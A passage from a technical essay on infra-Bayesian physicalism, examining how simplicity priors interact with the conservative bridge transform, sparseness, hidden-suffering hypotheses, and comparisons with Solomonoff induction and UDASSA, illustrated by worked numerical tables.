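where the physical state is dropped from each term before the terms are added. The transform comes first because the agent cannot directly average hypotheses that have different sets of physical states.

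The weights are therefore not part of the bridge transform, which uses only the hypothesis it is applied to, so replacing Br with the conservative transform CBr does not change them. The weights do not have to come from description lengths. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs hierarchical Bayes* suggests that hierarchical Bayes may be a better way to favour simple theories. An agent might divide its prior equally between broad theories and then divide each theory's share between its versions. A theory with no adjustable settings has only one version, which gets the whole share, while a theory with 1,000 possible settings has its share split between 1,000 versions. Definition 1.2 can use either these weights or Solomonoff's.

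With the new definitions, the weighted average also has to be a computationalist hypothesis. Ogren proved this for finite mixtures, but a Solomonoff-style prior mixes infinitely many hypotheses, which the published proposition does not cover. For a finite Γ, the gap is easy to close. Let H contain every sum p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …, where each hᵢ comes from the computationalist hypothesis Hᵢ and the weights pᵢ add up to at most 1. H then has the required properties:

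- **Support and relabelling:** Both conditions hold term by term, as they do for finite mixtures.
- **Mixtures:** A mixture of two such sums is a sum of mixtures, one from each Hᵢ.
- **Smaller contributions:** If a contribution is smaller than a sum in H, shrinking all the terms at each point by the same factor gives that contribution, and the shrunken terms still belong to their Hᵢ.
- **Limits:** Any convergent sequence of sums has a subsequence in which every term converges within its own Hᵢ. The terms after the n-th never have more mass than their total weight, which approaches zero as n grows, so the limit is also in H.

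The weights may add up to less than 1, as Solomonoff's can. The missing weight adds a loss of 0 to every act, so it does not change how the acts compare. The case of an infinite Γ is still open. Ogren expects the theory to extend to it smoothly but does not prove this.

### Eight bits against eighteen

The weights can appear in the formula without affecting what the agent does. Suppose hypothesis A takes 8 bits to describe and contains no hidden suffering. Hypothesis B takes 18 bits because it adds a sealed machine that runs a computation amounting to a person in agony. The two hypotheses predict the same observations. Their weights are 2^(−8) and 2^(−18), a ratio of 1,024 to 1, so B has a probability of 1/1,025, or about 0.001.

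The agent can now run the same computation itself. Its loss is 1 if the universe runs the computation at all and 0 otherwise.

| Transform | Act | Worst loss under A | Worst loss under B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Do not create the suffering | 0 | 1 | about 0.001 |
| Conservative | Create it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original | Do not create the suffering | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original | Create it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

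Under the conservative transform, creating the suffering raises the expected loss by about 0.999, nearly the full loss from the suffering. Under the original transform, A already allows for hidden suffering, so its worst case is as bad as B's. The agent is then indifferent to creating the suffering whatever the weights, even if B takes a million bits to describe.

The original transform does let the weights affect decisions about good computations. Suppose the sealed machine in B runs a happy life instead, and the agent's loss is 1 if the universe does not run that life. If the agent does nothing, its average worst loss is about 0.999 under either transform, and if it runs the life itself, the loss is 0. The simplicity prior therefore prevents the agent from relying on hidden happiness but, under the monotonicity principle, not from acting as if there were hidden suffering.

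A universe full of suffering could have the shorter description. For example, a hypothesis C, under which the universe runs every program, might take only 4 bits. C would then have 16 times the weight of A, and the agent would be about 94% sure that the agony already exists. Under the conservative transform, creating the agony now would raise the expected loss by only about 0.059, because it would make a difference only if A is true.

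Adding C does not make the agent more willing to trade suffering for happiness. Suppose someone offers to run a good computation, worth r, if the agent creates the agony. Under C, the universe already contains both the agony and the good computation, so the deal changes nothing. The agent's choice therefore depends only on A and B, and it refuses if r is less than 1,024/1,025, as it did before C was added.

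Only hypotheses with hidden suffering but no hidden happiness could mislead the agent. Matolcsi saw no reason to expect more hidden torture than hidden ice cream. The simplicity prior supports his view, since a machine that runs only torture takes extra bits to specify, and one that runs only ice cream should take about as many.

The ratio of 1,024 to 1 still depends on the choice of universal computer. On a different one, A might take 18 bits and B only 8, and creating the suffering would then raise the expected loss by about 0.001. Enough evidence outweighs this choice when two hypotheses predict different observations, but A and B predict the same ones. Without the monotonicity principle, an agent's willingness to create suffering can therefore depend permanently on which universal computer its designers used to measure simplicity.

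### Programs that run only if they must

Hypothesis A did not need a clause saying that there is no sealed machine. That conclusion followed from Kosoy's conservative transform through the sparseness assumption, under which a program runs only if there is a reason it must.

The 2021 theory already contained a similar idea. In Kosoy's account of quantum mechanics, each measurement has the usual quantum probabilities, but the correlations between measurements that cannot be made together are left open. She told Filan that the worst case is the one with the fewest computations, as if the universe were "really lazy". She attributed this to the monotonicity principle, under which an agent never counts a computation as bad, so running fewer of them never makes the outcome better.

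Sparseness therefore followed from the agent's pessimism and preferences rather than from a belief about the world. Under the original transform, an agent that disliked computations would have faced the opposite worst case, a universe that runs every computation. The conservative transform makes sparseness part of the belief, so it applies whatever the agent values. The assumption can still be made without the monotonicity principle, but it can no longer be justified as caution.

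Its main support is that it matches ordinary judgement. If someone unplugs a lamp from a computer, few people would say that the lamp might still be computing something. The objection, as the closed box example showed, is that it draws a confident conclusion from ignorance, since a physicist who describes a room without mentioning what is in the box has not claimed that the box is empty.

The simplicity prior makes this problem worse, because leaving things out shortens a description. A may take only 8 bits because it leaves out the contents of the box, in which case A and B could both be true of the same room. The prior gives A 1,024 times the weight of B for being less specific, and the conservative transform treats what A omits as absent. The agent ends up 99.9% sure that there is no hidden suffering, although it has no evidence about the box.

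The agent could avoid this by expressing its ignorance directly as a belief about pairs (y, α) and counting "nothing else is running" as a separate hypothesis with its own length. Suppose the lengths are 8, 12 and 18 bits.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Relative weight | Worst loss if the agent does not create the suffering | Worst loss if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything may be running in the box | 8 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
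| Nothing else is running | 12 | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| The agony is running in the box | 18 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | | about 0.941 | 1 |

Creating the suffering now raises the expected loss by about 0.059 instead of 0.999, so the agent would still refuse to do it for an ice cream worth 0.01. But if "nothing else is running" took 16 bits, its relative weight would fall to 4, the increase would be about 0.004, and the agent would create the suffering. Its decision therefore depends on how many bits it takes to rule out other computations.

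That number depends on what the prior measures. One approach assigns weights to descriptions of the physical world and then applies a transform. A short description that leaves out the box's contents then becomes "anything may be running" under the original transform and "nothing else is running" under the conservative one. A second approach measures the length of beliefs about pairs (y, α), so both statements must be stated explicitly. When a reader asked about the second approach in 2021, Kosoy replied that it might be roughly equivalent to the first for the original theory. For the conservative transform, the difference could determine whether the agent is willing to create suffering.

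### Razors in other theories

Solomonoff induction uses a simplicity prior without any monotonicity principle. Its learner averages over programs instead of looking for the worst case, and a designer can assign a negative reward to any observation. However, bridge rules add to the complexity of its hypotheses, and its guarantee applies only if a computable process generates the observations. The prior still depends on the choice of universal computer, and no real machine can run the method exactly.

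A further difficulty is that two programs can print the same observations even though only one of them simulates a person in agony. The learner's predictions are the same for both. A designer could make the loss depend on what a program computes internally, but would then need a test for whether one program runs another. The bridge transform is an attempt at such a test.

A learner that uses Solomonoff's prior may not discover physicalism for itself, even though the prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. For a selfish agent, physicalism amounts to an ordinary theory with an unusual prior, but Kosoy and Appel point out that specifying this prior requires the agent's source code. An agent that uses Solomonoff's prior exactly is uncomputable, so it has no finite source code. A computable agent that is highly intelligent by their measure has a long source code, so it would give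 physicalism little weight and need a lot of data to learn it. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with access to a computer might get around this if the computer could run a short version of the agent.

UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption") applies Solomonoff's prior to individual experiences. A program that outputs an experience usually has two parts, one that generates a universe and one that locates the experience within it. If the parts have lengths u and a, the program's weight is 2^(−(u + a)). An experience counts in proportion to the total weight of the programs that output it, and bad experiences count negatively.

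Suppose an agent with this view is offered Matolcsi's deal, and the victim and the child have addresses of about the same length. UDASSA then scales the torture and the ice cream by about the same factor, so the agent refuses, as the even-handed Bayesian did.

UDASSA also treats copies differently from infra-Bayesian physicalism, where an exact duplicate adds nothing. In UDASSA, if a duplicate victim has an address as short as the first victim's, the total weight of the experience doubles. But no complete address is the beginning of another, so the weights of all the addresses in a universe add up to at most 1. If the first victim's address takes 30 bits, duplicates in that universe can make the suffering count at most 2^30 times as much.

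UDASSA still penalizes observers who take more bits to locate, and the penalty now affects how much people matter. If the description that locates one person is 10 bits longer than another's, that person's suffering counts for about a thousandth as much. A simulation may also count for more on a larger computer, or one with thicker wires, if that makes it easier to locate. Kosoy's rule for copies avoids this consequence. Like Solomonoff induction, UDASSA is uncomputable and depends on the choice of universal computer.

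### A simplicity prior for physicalists

Infra-Bayesian physicalism could avoid some of these drawbacks, but it does not yet have a definite simplicity prior. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel listed "a natural candidate for the Solomonoff prior for physicalist hypotheses" as something still to be defined. The following year, Kosoy told Filan that it was not hard to imagine how to construct one, and referred him to one of her old posts.

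That post, *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage*, replaces Solomonoff's programs with programs that can flip fair coins and consult an oracle, an unlimited list of bits about which the agent assumes nothing. For each program, every way of filling in the list gives one probability distribution, and these distributions and their mixtures form a credal set. A program's weight again halves with each extra bit of length. The result is an infinite mixture of credal sets, which Kosoy called the "universal incomplete prior".

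She designed it for an agent that is separate from its environment and chooses by minimax regret. To adapt it to physicalism, one could let each program print an assignment of outputs and a physical state. The faulty lamp is easy to describe in this form. The program reads one oracle bit, uses it as the output, and then flips coins to set the lamp with the right probabilities for that output. Adding all the smaller contributions gives the belief Θ from the original example.

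Suppose someone has unplugged the lamp, so that it no longer depends on the program's output. If the description reads the output from the oracle, the conservative transform implies that nothing runs the program. If the description uses a coin flip instead, the agent assigns the output a precise probability of 1/2, with no Knightian uncertainty, so the program counts as running. The two descriptions may be equally long. If they have equal weight and the program amounts to a person in agony, the agent's expected loss is 0.5 before it does anything, and creating the agony raises it by only 0.5. Using a simplicity prior with physicalism therefore requires a reason to favour descriptions that leave the outputs of unrun programs open.

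Later work does not appear to supply such a prior. In her review a year after publication, Kosoy reported little progress on the theory's open problems. Ogren's 2025 article changes the definition of a hypothesis but does not specify how to weight hypotheses by length. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines Solomonoff's prior for sequences of observations, but a physicalist agent needs one for joint beliefs about physics and the outputs of programs.
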